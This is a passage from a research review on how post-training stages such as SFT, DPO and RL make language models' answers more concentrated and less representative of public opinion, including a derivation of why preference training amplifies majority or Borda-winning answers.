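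For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, without seeing the options. A judge model then matched each reply to one of Pew's four answers. The base models continued an interview transcript, in which an earlier line gave the participant's party or other characteristic. The post-trained models were told to simulate a survey participant. For estimation, each model wrote the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers, where lower is better and a uniform guess scores 0.582.

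| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The base models were better emulators in every pair and every condition, by both Wasserstein and TV distance. The post-trained models were generally better estimators, but the two 7B versions were practically tied, and neither beat a uniform guess. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, had the best estimates, at 0.267.

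The 32B base model was about equally accurate at estimation and emulation. Post-training cut its estimation error by about a quarter but raised its emulation error by almost half. The gap between what a model reports about a population and how it answers, which Liu and colleagues also measured, can therefore widen greatly during post-training.

The base models did better than their post-trained versions but still weren't accurate. They beat a uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance but in only 11 of 21 by TV distance. They tended to put probability near the right answers on the scale without getting the share of each answer right.

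The different prompts could have contributed to the gap, but two of the researchers' other choices should have helped the post-trained models. The researchers sampled these models at temperature 1.5 to encourage variety and, when simulating the whole public, told them to reflect the full range of American opinion. Even so, the post-trained models' replies to the same question were 8 to 14 times as similar in wording as the base models' replies. The judge is another source of error. It agreed with a human coder on 74% of a sample and could not match 13% to 21% of the base models' replies to any answer. In a separate test on Qwen3 models that used first-token probabilities and so needed no judge, the base versions were again closer to people at every size.

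The two versions also made opposite errors about how much groups differ. The researchers measured the TV distance between the answers of each pair of the six groups. On average, the base models shrank these distances to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The base models also ranked the pairs by distance more accurately, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

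Over-concentration within each group can produce this kind of exaggeration. If 60% of one group say yes and 60% of another say no, the groups are 20 points apart. A model that always gives each group's majority answer puts them 100 points apart, even though it gets the majority answer right for both.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that these results arise because a base model can write in the voices of many different people, while post-training steers it towards a single character, the helpful assistant. When a user asks the post-trained model to answer as a Republican, it gives the assistant's impression of one, and those impressions vary less than real Republicans' answers do. The same account explains the better estimates, since a helpful assistant will use what it knows to answer a factual question about public opinion.

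They also offer a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes outputs less varied, with no assistant character involved. Their experiment can't distinguish this from the assistant-character explanation. To do so, they propose finding the stage at which the variety disappears and checking whether a model's simulations of different groups all pass through the same internal representations. If post-training only sharpened the existing probabilities, the model's top answer would also stay the same, whereas an assistant character with its own views could change it.

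### Questions that divide people

Excess concentration distorts a population's views most when people are divided. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found a matching pattern in 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, using questions from 20 datasets on opinions, moral dilemmas and other subjects. On a scale where 0 is as good as a uniform guess and 100 is a perfect match, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions with a strong consensus. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more and disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8. On the most divisive questions, post-training lowered scores.

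Hu and colleagues used a statistical breakdown to split the effect of post-training into two parts. They attributed −1.74 points to the post-trained models' less varied output and +6.46 points to everything else, which they think is probably better instruction following. However, they used token probabilities for the base models and verbalized distributions for the post-trained ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of changing the method.

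The scoring may also explain part of the trend. A base model that spreads its probability almost evenly across the answers comes closer to people's responses the more evenly people are split, regardless of how much information it has about their opinions. Almost any better-informed model will therefore have a smaller advantage over it as disagreement grows. The pattern is still relevant to contested questions because the post-trained models did worse on them, but it is weak evidence that base models have more information about what divides people.

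### Whether the favoured answer changes

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) avoided the prompt problem by giving both versions the same long list of examples. The examples came from the Smartvote answers of 192 politicians elected to the Swiss parliament. Each prompt contained 60 questions with one politician's yes or no answers, followed by a new statement about values, and the model had to predict that politician's response. The bias score for a statement was the model's average probability of yes minus the share of politicians who said yes.

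On two of the seven statements, post-training changed the sign of at least one Llama 3.1 model's bias by a wide margin. One was that it is best for a child if a parent stays home full-time. The other was that digitalisation offers far more opportunities than risks. Adding the bias scores back to the politicians' own shares gives the models' average probability of yes:

| | Stay-at-home parent | Digitalisation |
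|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 30% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 48% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 1% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 51% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained | 3% | 90% |

Most politicians rejected the statement on parenting. The base models were roughly undecided, so they overstated support for it. The post-trained models erred in the other direction, rejecting it almost every time and overstating the majority's share by 27 to 29 points. This population-consensus bias, measured against members of parliament, appeared only after post-training.

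On the digitalisation statement, post-training moved the smaller model from the majority's answer to the minority's and brought the larger one almost exactly into line with the politicians. The politicians were more evenly split on the other five statements, where post-training moved the average probability by at most 23 points.

Seven statements are too few to show how often such reversals happen. The study also included a pair of OLMo models, but the base version answered no to everything, so comparing the two reveals little about opinions. Haller and colleagues found that the 70B Llama model predicted individual politicians with 55% accuracy before post-training and 84% after. Base models are therefore not always better at matching people, even when both versions have the same examples to learn from.

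Other evidence suggests that post-training usually changes a model's confidence more than its top answer. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) had models predict individual people's answers to World Values Survey questions from some of their other answers. Gemma 3 12B's top prediction was right 42.1% of the time before post-training and 40.4% after. But its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability it gave to a person's real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. Qwen3 14B changed similarly, but Llama 3.1 8B's loss rose only from 1.57 to 1.76, so the effect depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. Some of the lost probability may have gone to words that weren't answers.

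Across all the tasks in that study, which ranged from opinions to draws from numerical distributions, post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in 7. The researchers gave each post-trained model the best of three prompt formats, so an unsuitable prompt is unlikely to explain the reductions.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) also found a loss of accuracy, using psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. The average effect was small, about 0.1 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, though it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This loss counts against the idea that post-training only sharpens the probabilities. But many of the experiments involve reasoning problems, on which post-training may replace a typical human mistake with the correct answer. Opinion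 questions have no correct answer to learn, so the favoured answer may change less.

Post-training can also bring a model's answers closer to those of survey respondents. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), the post-trained versions of OLMo 2 7B matched people less well than the base model on OpinionQA and one other set of surveys, but better on the World Values Survey. On the two sets where the match got worse, recalibrating the probabilities helped the post-trained versions much more than the base model, as one would expect if overconfidence caused much of the decline.

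Matched pairs therefore give good evidence that post-training usually makes answers more concentrated, often more so than people's. They give much weaker evidence about whether it moves answers towards the majority's. Post-training can change which answer a model favours, but the Llama results include moves both towards and away from the majority. None of these studies counted how often a model's top answer was the public's most common one before and after post-training, which would show whether post-training favours majority answers in particular.

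## Changes at each stage of post-training

A few developers release checkpoints, saved versions of the model from the end of each training stage, along with the finished assistant. Researchers can ask every checkpoint the same questions and attribute a change in the answers from one checkpoint to the next to the training stage between them. If a model answers yes to the car question 60% of the time before SFT, 80% after it and 95% after preference training, SFT added 20 points and preference training 15. Most of this work uses OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. All three have versions that went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable results.

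The amount attributed to a stage depends on the stages before it. Preference training added the 15 points to a model that had already been through SFT. The same training might add 30 points or none if applied directly to the base model. The change from the base model to SFT is the hardest to measure, because a base model usually needs a different prompt from an assistant. The SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints can all take the same chat template, so comparisons among them are easier to interpret.

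### Where answers become more concentrated

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measured concentration by telling the model how often to give each answer. It used five targets: a fair coin, a 70–30 split, an even spread over five numbers, and two uneven distributions over five options. The researchers sampled each checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B 200 times per target at temperature 1, then calculated the total variation (TV) distance between its answers and the target. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RL. SFT and DPO each account for a little over 40% of the increase.

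A program that always gave one of the target's most likely answers would have an error of 0.540 on these targets, and one that guessed at random would have an error of 0.180. The finished model is therefore much closer to giving a single answer than to guessing. The base model has a lower error than the finished model but still does worse than random guessing, so the lower error isn't evidence that it follows the targets well. Its answers may just be more spread out.

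The finished version of Qwen2.5 7B scored exactly 0.540, and its error on each of the five targets also matched the one-answer program's, so it gave a most likely answer essentially every time. This is full population-consensus bias, except that the prompt told the model which answer was most common. The post-trained version of Mistral 7B had an error of 0.73 on a target that put 40% on each end of a five-point scale. Always choosing one end would give an error of only 0.60, so the model must often have chosen options that the target made rare or ruled out. A rise in error can therefore come from favouring the wrong answer as well as from concentration.

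Mistral's average error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after post-training, which its developer describes as SFT without RLHF. A large increase evidently does not require preference training.

The base models saw three worked examples before each question, while the assistants received a chat template and no examples. To check whether this difference caused the first increase, the researchers kept the worked examples for every version and changed only the weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They subtracted the base model's weights from the trained model's to get the update, then added a fraction α of it back to the base model:

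weights = base + α × (trained − base).

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the trained model. Setting α = 1.25 goes a quarter further than the developer's training did, in the same direction. The table shows the average error.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to finished model | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

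OLMo 2's error stayed flat for the first quarter of the update and then rose steadily. The probability of the model's top answer also rose, from 0.40 in the base model to 0.48 at α = 1 and 0.55 at α = 1.25. In Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.59 to 0.85 and 0.95 at the same points.

OLMo 2's SFT version scored 0.317 with the worked examples and 0.321 with the chat template, so the difference in prompt format accounts for almost none of the SFT increase. For Qwen2.5, the worked examples lowered the finished model's error from 0.540 to 0.459, so prompt format accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the finished model and the base model.

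Further training doesn't always concentrate the answers. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model after trillions more tokens of pretraining on ordinary text and code, with a focus on code and no instruction tuning. Its error was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original base model. This is only one model, so the result may not hold for others.

SFT plays a much larger role in tests with one-word answers. Parikh's census asked 105 models to name a tree, a fruit and so on. Parikh also gave the census's 96 prompts to open checkpoints, 20 times each. A checkpoint's score is the average of −log₂ p, in bits, where p is roughly the share of the other models' answers that match the checkpoint's answer. A score one bit lower means that the checkpoint's answers are about twice as common among the other models.

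| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

In the 32-billion-parameter model, 92% of the total movement towards other models' answers happened during SFT. The model's answers also became less varied. Their entropy fell from 3.19 to 1.35 bits during SFT, and only to 1.09 bits afterwards. Tülu 3 moved slightly away from the other models after SFT.

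These base models had to continue the prompt without worked examples, so part of the change between the base and SFT models comes from learning to answer the question at all. This makes SFT's effect on word choice look larger than it was.

### The same stage can have opposite effects

The effect of SFT depends on the examples the developer uses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three lines of Olmo 3 7B. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. RL-Zero is trained from the base model with reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

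The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics to creative writing. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with related meanings, and measured diversity as the average distance between embeddings. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained.

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
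|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came at SFT, while Instruct lost a large part of its diversity at DPO. However, Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. This second round of SFT, on different data, raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level.

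Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Two other models wrote the reasoning examples for Think, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Their explanation is plausible, but the two rounds of SFT also started from different models, and retraining a very repetitive model on almost any new text might make it more varied. Starting Instruct's SFT from the base model would distinguish between these explanations.

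The 15-task average is also an uncertain guide to opinions, because diversity can fall when a model eliminates wrong answers, which opinion questions don't have. A model's answers to a mathematics problem become less diverse when it stops making mistakes, and that loss is harmless. On a set of programming problems, the drop in diversity was only 38% as large when the researchers compared correct answers alone.

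On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial subjects, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity, more than its average loss. Yet when Karouzos and colleagues used a second model to check pairs of responses for contradictions, Think's responses still contradicted each other on balance, while Instruct's did not. Responses can therefore become much more alike while still differing in the positions they express. The researchers couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

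Later training can also make a model less repetitive. Parikh's panel included DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2, which descend from the same base model. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in 7. DeepSeek trained V3.2 further and used a new reinforcement learning recipe, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

### Where the favoured answers come from

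When a checkpoint gives an answer more often after SFT, that answer may have newly become the model's most likely one, or it may already have been the most likely and gained probability. To tell which, Parikh took the most common answers among the 105 models, about six per category, and measured the probability each checkpoint assigned to them. Of these answers, the base versions already gave the highest probability to the other models' top answer in 56% to 68% of categories, depending on the model, compared with 17% by chance.

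For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but that answer's share of the candidates' probability rose from 44% to 58%. In this test, SFT made the model's preferences more concentrated while leaving their overall direction about the same. The test covered only answers that were common among other models, so it would miss a base model's preference for an answer that those models rarely give.

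The base models' preferences don't simply follow how often words appear in text. The models' top answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of 96 categories, even when Parikh considered only answers that some model had given. "Potato" is about three times as common in English as "carrot", but the models chose it in only 4 of 828 answers when they had to name a vegetable. The models gave their top answer 63% of the time, while a program that chose among their answers in proportion to word frequency would give it 12% of the time on average.

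This rules out raw frequency as the main explanation, but not pretraining. A frequency count includes every mention of potatoes in recipes, whereas a model learns what tends to follow a particular context. Carrots may be the more usual example when someone writes about vegetables in general. For opinions, the equivalent would be a policy that writers often mention but rarely recommend.

SFT can also introduce an answer. Across Parikh's panel, models told to pick any word chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The Olmo 3.1 32B base model never chose it in 199 attempts. It was the model's most common answer after SFT, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL. Only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples contain the word, but some of those include a simulated random-word tool that returns it more often than any other word. The model may have learned the answer from the tool's outputs, though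 nobody has tested this by retraining it without those examples. The smaller Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models never gave the word at any stage.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, ran a more direct experiment on opinions. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models rather than using finished checkpoints, so they could change the data while keeping the starting model fixed. For SFT they used either WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of mostly practical tasks written by a model. They saved checkpoints during training and gave each one 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o then classified five responses per question as supporting, neutral towards or opposing the topic. Its labels agreed with the researchers' judgement on 92% of a sample.

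The two datasets produced different stances. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral response by 38 points, mostly within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral response by 1 point and that of a supportive response by 15. The researchers suggest that WildChat makes models more neutral because its responses come from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, the added neutrality reflects GPT-3.5's responses more than any public's opinion.

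The researchers then did preference training on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of compared responses. They tried three methods: PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm; DPO; and SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. Each cell below gives the percentage-point change in support, neutrality and opposition.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5, −5, +1 | +7, −13, +6 | +11, −10, 0 |
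| Immigration | +11, −10, 0 | +2, −12, +10 | +18, −17, −1 |
| Climate change | +20, −18, −1 | +1, −10, +10 | +27, −24, −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal and conclude that preference training rarely alters the stances that SFT sets. That description fits some cases but not all. SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than the 15-point rise that Alpaca produced on immigration. Neutrality also fell in all nine cases. PPO and SimPO mostly turned neutral responses into support, while DPO turned them into opposition on two topics and split them almost evenly between support and opposition on abortion.

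The researchers attribute the smaller changes to common datasets, where the preferred and rejected responses usually take similar stances. If both responses to a question about the car ban support it, preferring the clearer one teaches the model little about which stance to take. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two responses took clearly different stances, preference training could change the model's stance, and the result depended on the algorithm.

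The experiment shows that post-training data can change which side a model takes, but it does not compare the model's stances with survey data. A model that becomes more supportive of immigration moves towards the majority opinion in some countries and away from it in others. Each topic score is also an average over 50 questions, so it does not show how support varies between questions. A score of 60% could mean that the model supports the topic in 60% of its responses to every question, or that it always supports it on 30 questions and never on the other 20.

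### What happens to estimates of public opinion

Post-training can affect a model's estimates of public opinion differently from its own answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested GPT-4o on 100 five-option questions from OpinionQA, comparing emulation (pooling the answers of 100 simulated Americans) with estimation (having the model write down its estimate of the survey results). The average total variation distance from the survey was 0.46 for emulation and 0.22 for estimation.

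The repetition described earlier helps explain the gap. For 80% of the persona-question pairs, the model gave the same answer in more than 90% of its 50 calls. More realistic personas didn't help. When the researchers modelled them on people who had answered each question, the distance was 0.48. Even on the 25 questions where the model's estimates were worst, they had a smaller average error than its pooled answers, 0.34 against 0.49.

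Some of this certainty depends on the exact prompt. Varying the option order, question wording and persona position between calls reduced the distance for pooled answers from 0.46 to 0.36. A model can therefore give the same answer every time to one version of a question and a different answer to another, so 50 identical replies to one version are weaker evidence of a fixed opinion than they seem.

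OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's checkpoints, so this test can't show at which stage the gap appeared. The ability to describe a distribution seems to come early, however. When asked for lists of 20 answers that followed each of the five stated targets, the Llama 3.1 8B base model had TV distances between 0.01 and 0.17, and the post-trained version had distances between 0.02 and 0.10. Copying percentages from a prompt is much easier than knowing what the public thinks, though.

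For real opinions, post-training has mixed effects on a model's estimates. In the OLMo 2 7B comparison mentioned earlier from *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, post-training brought the percentages the model wrote closer to the World Values Survey but further from OpinionQA and the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. The same model's sampling error rose at every stage.

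The researchers suspect that the post-training data fit the populations in the World Values Survey better than those in the other two surveys. But the surveys also differ in subject and wording, and the test used only 40, 38 and 14 questions from them. The table compares the finished model's estimates with its sampled answers (five per question), using the alignment score, where 100% is a perfect match.

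| Survey | Written estimate | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 86.6% | 74.9% |
| OpinionQA | 65.4% | 72.3% |
| Wellcome Global Monitor | 59.8% | 67.7% |

On the two surveys where post-training made the estimates worse, the finished model's estimates of public opinion were less accurate than its sampled answers, the opposite of GPT-4o's result. Model size may be part of the reason, since Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-training improved the estimates of Olmo 3 32B but not those of the 7B version. However, three other small models' estimates on OpinionQA were more accurate than their sampled answers, so size can't be the whole explanation.

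### Why the studies point to different stages

SFT accounts for 41% of the rise in OLMo 2's sampling error, 92% of Olmo 3.1 32B's movement towards other models' words, and effectively all of the diversity that Olmo 3 Think lost. How researchers prompted the base models probably explains some of the differences between these figures, because it determines the starting point for SFT.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, show that this starting point is sensitive to how the example responses in the prompt are formatted. They gave the base versions of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B three example questions with responses, either with formatting marks such as bullet points and asterisks for emphasis or with the same content in plain text. A separate model then discarded any of the models' responses that were irrelevant, unfinished or full of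 stray text. It discarded 9% of the Olmo 3 base model's responses after the formatted examples and 24% after the plain ones. For Tülu 3's base model, the figures were 9% and 18%. For most post-trained models, it discarded less than 4%.

The formatting marks are unrelated to the subject of a question, but they made the base models much more likely to give a usable response. Like the cheerful opening that made base models' metaphors more uniform, they may work by suggesting that the text comes from an assistant. Failed responses are varied, so if a researcher keeps them, a base model will look more diverse than its real answers are, and SFT will seem to reduce the diversity of answers more than it does.

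The results fit this account, since SFT's share was smallest when the base model saw worked examples and much larger when it had to continue a bare prompt. But those tests also differed in their models and tasks. The best evidence that SFT has a real effect comes from the experiments that kept the prompt the same and changed the weights.

Qiu and colleagues use the base models only as a reference and focus on the later checkpoints, which all had the same prompts. Disagreements about these later stages must therefore come from something other than differences in prompts. In Parikh's test, DPO moved Tülu 3's one-word answers slightly away from those of other models. In Qiu and colleagues' test, DPO made the long responses of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 more alike, reducing the embedding distance between them from 0.252 to 0.172. RL reduced it only slightly further, to 0.164.

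Both results can be true, because DPO could make models' explanations, recommendations and caveats more alike without changing which tree a model names, and a one-word answer includes none of these. Embedding distance also captures only part of how similar two responses are. In Qiu and colleagues' study with human readers, embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with judgements of whether two responses had the same meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched individual sentences. Embedding similarity was almost unrelated to whether readers thought the responses were written in a similar way. The two models' responses converged in content but became more different in their use of headings and stock openings.

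Stance is separate from the other measures, so they can't show when population-consensus bias appears. None of these studies reports, for each checkpoint, both how often the model's top answer matches the public's and how far the model overstates that answer's share. Suppose a base model argues for the car ban in 60% of its responses and against it in 40%, matching the split among residents. After SFT, it writes a balanced essay every time, but still answers yes 60% of the time when it has to choose in a survey. After DPO, it ends each essay by recommending the ban, and its forced answers rise to 95% yes. In this example, all of the population-consensus bias arises at DPO, even though most of the loss in text diversity happened earlier, at SFT.

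## Why preference training favours the majority answer

Pretraining penalises a model for deviating from the split of opinion in its training text, so the best possible base model expresses a view 60% of the time if 60% of the text supports it. Preference training has no such penalty, so if 60% of annotators prefer a response that supports the car ban, a model can score best by supporting the ban almost every time, even when the data perfectly record the annotators' disagreement.

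### From a 60–40 split to near certainty

Developers usually train RLHF's scoring model, called the reward model, with the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response y to response z depends only on the difference between their scores, r(y) and r(z):

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))).

If a share p of annotators prefer y over z, the best-fitting scores for the two answers differ by log(p/(1 − p)). For a 60–40 split, the difference is log 1.5, or about 0.41. At this stage, the 40% share who preferred z can still be calculated from the two scores.

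The developer then adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀).

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model, which is the base model or, more often, its SFT version. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses from π. It is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises that movement.

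Suppose y and z are the only possible responses. The starting model gives y with probability b, the trained model gives it with probability q, and d is the difference between the scores. Apart from a constant, the developer is maximising

qd − β[q log(q/b) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − b))].

The slope is zero when log(q/(1 − q)) = log(b/(1 − b)) + d/β. Since d = log(p/(1 − p)), this means that

q/(1 − q) = b/(1 − b) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

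The final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the annotators' odds to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived an equivalent formula and used it to argue that preference training greatly over-represents majorities. It applies to DPO as well, because DPO has the same optimum. If the starting odds are even, the trained model's share of y is:

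| Annotators who prefer y | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With even starting odds, training with a given β has the same effect as sampling at temperature β from a model that matches the annotators exactly. But training builds the low temperature into the model's probabilities, so a user who samples at temperature 1 still gets the concentrated answers.

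The trained model's answers also depend on the starting model's odds. If the starting model and the annotators both favour yes by 60 to 40, their odds multiply, and the trained model answers yes 69% of the time even at β = 1. If they disagree, the trained model's favoured answer depends on β. Suppose the starting model answers yes only 10% of the time, while 60% of annotators prefer yes. The trained model then answers yes 14% of the time at β = 1 and 87% of the time at β = 0.1. The favoured answer switches at a β of about 0.18, so a weak penalty can change which answer the model favours as well as how strongly it favours it.

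These figures assume unlimited data and perfect training, and real training may fall well short of both. The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

### Separating variety from closeness to the starting model

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the goal of maximising average reward. A model maximises average reward by always giving the highest-scoring response, and the KL penalty only limits this tendency. Slocum and colleagues instead blame the KL penalty, but the first explanation fits their own formula better. In that formula, a weaker penalty produces more concentrated answers, and with no penalty the best model would give the higher-scoring response every time.

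The criticism of the penalty is partly right, because one coefficient, β, controls two things. The KL divergence equals a cross-entropy minus an entropy. The cross-entropy is low when the starting model would probably give the same responses, and the entropy is high when the responses are varied. A developer who lowers β so that the model can learn more from annotators therefore also weakens the incentive for variety.

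The remedy in *Diverse Preference Learning*, called Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own coefficient. The developer maximises the average reward plus α times the entropy, minus β times the cross-entropy, which changes the optimum to

q/(1 − q) = (b/(1 − b))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α).

Standard training is the case where α = β. Setting α = 1 and keeping β at 0.1 leaves the annotators' odds unchanged and greatly reduces the influence of the starting odds. In the example where the starting model answered yes 10% of the time and 60% of annotators preferred yes, the trained model would answer yes 55% of the time, instead of 87% under standard training.

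Slocum and colleagues tested the method on versions of Mistral 7B. As they raised α, responses became more varied but eventually worse. They stayed coherent, however, at settings where raising the sampling temperature produced gibberish. The best results came from values of α between standard training and full proportionality. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, for example, a 60–40 split among annotators would still become 88–12.

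They also ran one test on opinions. Their models wrote 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass Test, and GPT-4o mini rated each response on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Doubling α relative to β made the stances on a typical statement more varied than under standard DPO, which is consistent with the theory about concentration. But the test didn't compare the models' stances with those of a public or the annotators, so it can't show whether the standard model favoured a majority's answer. The scale also had no neutral point. In one published example, the DPO model wrote a balanced essay on whether class divides people more than nationality does, and GPT-4o mini rated it as disagreement.

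Sharpening can help when annotators disagree because some of them made mistakes. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, raters disagree with each other 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. If 60% of annotators pick the correct answer to a factual question and 40% pick a wrong one, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time has improved on them. But the comparisons don't show whether a 60–40 split comes from mistakes or from a real difference of opinion, and standard training treats both the same way.

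### Three or more answers

With only two responses, the one that most annotators prefer always gets the higher score, but with three or more, the highest score can go to a response that few people would choose first.

Slocum and colleagues extend their formula to several responses by assuming that a single set of scores can explain every comparison. A response's influence then depends on the share of annotators who like it best. That assumption often fails when people's tastes differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the Bradley–Terry model pools comparisons from people who want different things, the learned scores rank the responses by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of responses is compared equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of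 people who prefer it to each of the others. With three options, it is equivalent to giving two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third.

Suppose the responses recommend banning cars (A), charging them to enter the centre (B) or leaving things as they are (C). Of the annotators, 40% rank them A, B, C; 35% rank them C, B, A; and 25% rank them B, C, A. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to their comparisons and applying the KL formula, with equal starting probabilities, gives:

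| Answer | First choice of | Borda points per 100 annotators | Model's share, β = 1 | Model's share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ban cars | 40% | 80 | 25% | 0.2% |
| B, charge them | 25% | 125 | 45% | 98.2% |
| C, no change | 35% | 95 | 30% | 1.6% |

The charge wins even though it has the fewest first choices, because 60% of annotators prefer it to a ban and 65% prefer it to no change. It is also the median answer, with 40% of first choices on one side of it and 35% on the other. A model trained on these comparisons would have a strong population-consensus bias towards the median answer.

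Even at β = 1, the model's shares rank the three answers in the reverse order of the annotators' first choices. Soft Preference Learning wouldn't correct this, because the order comes from the scores, not the penalty. Its guarantee of proportional representation holds when there are two answers or when the Bradley–Terry model can describe the population.

The same arithmetic could explain why assistants often write balanced essays. If answer A supports the ban, answer C opposes it and answer B presents both sides, B can win as everyone's tolerable second choice. Nobody has tested this explanation, but Lake and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat usually presented both sides of controversial questions when its base version took one side.

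A Borda winner can also defeat an answer that a majority likes best. If 60% of annotators rank the options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then A gets 120 points per 100 annotators and B gets 140. Preference training would favour B, although 60% of annotators would choose A. It rewards broad acceptability, which often but not always coincides with the majority's view.

This result depends on which responses annotators compare. If the model that generates the responses never produces C, annotators compare only A with B, and A wins by 60 to 40. Developers usually collect comparisons of model-written responses, so the theorem's assumption that every pair is equally common is unlikely to hold exactly.

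Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from richer families. Most customers would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but harms the students who need the grant much more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone.

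One simulation used options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. Options above 0.8 were worth twice their number in half of cases and nothing in the other half, so they had the highest average value. But these divisive options won only about half of their comparisons, while the best of the uncontroversial options won almost 90%. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and ranked the divisive options well below the uncontroversial ones.

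Their test on real data concerned a different kind of disagreement. Half of the comparisons in HH-RLHF reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, a reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. Pooling conflicting judgements therefore changes which responses a reward model scores higher, but this experiment doesn't show that pooling leads the model to favour compromise positions on political questions.

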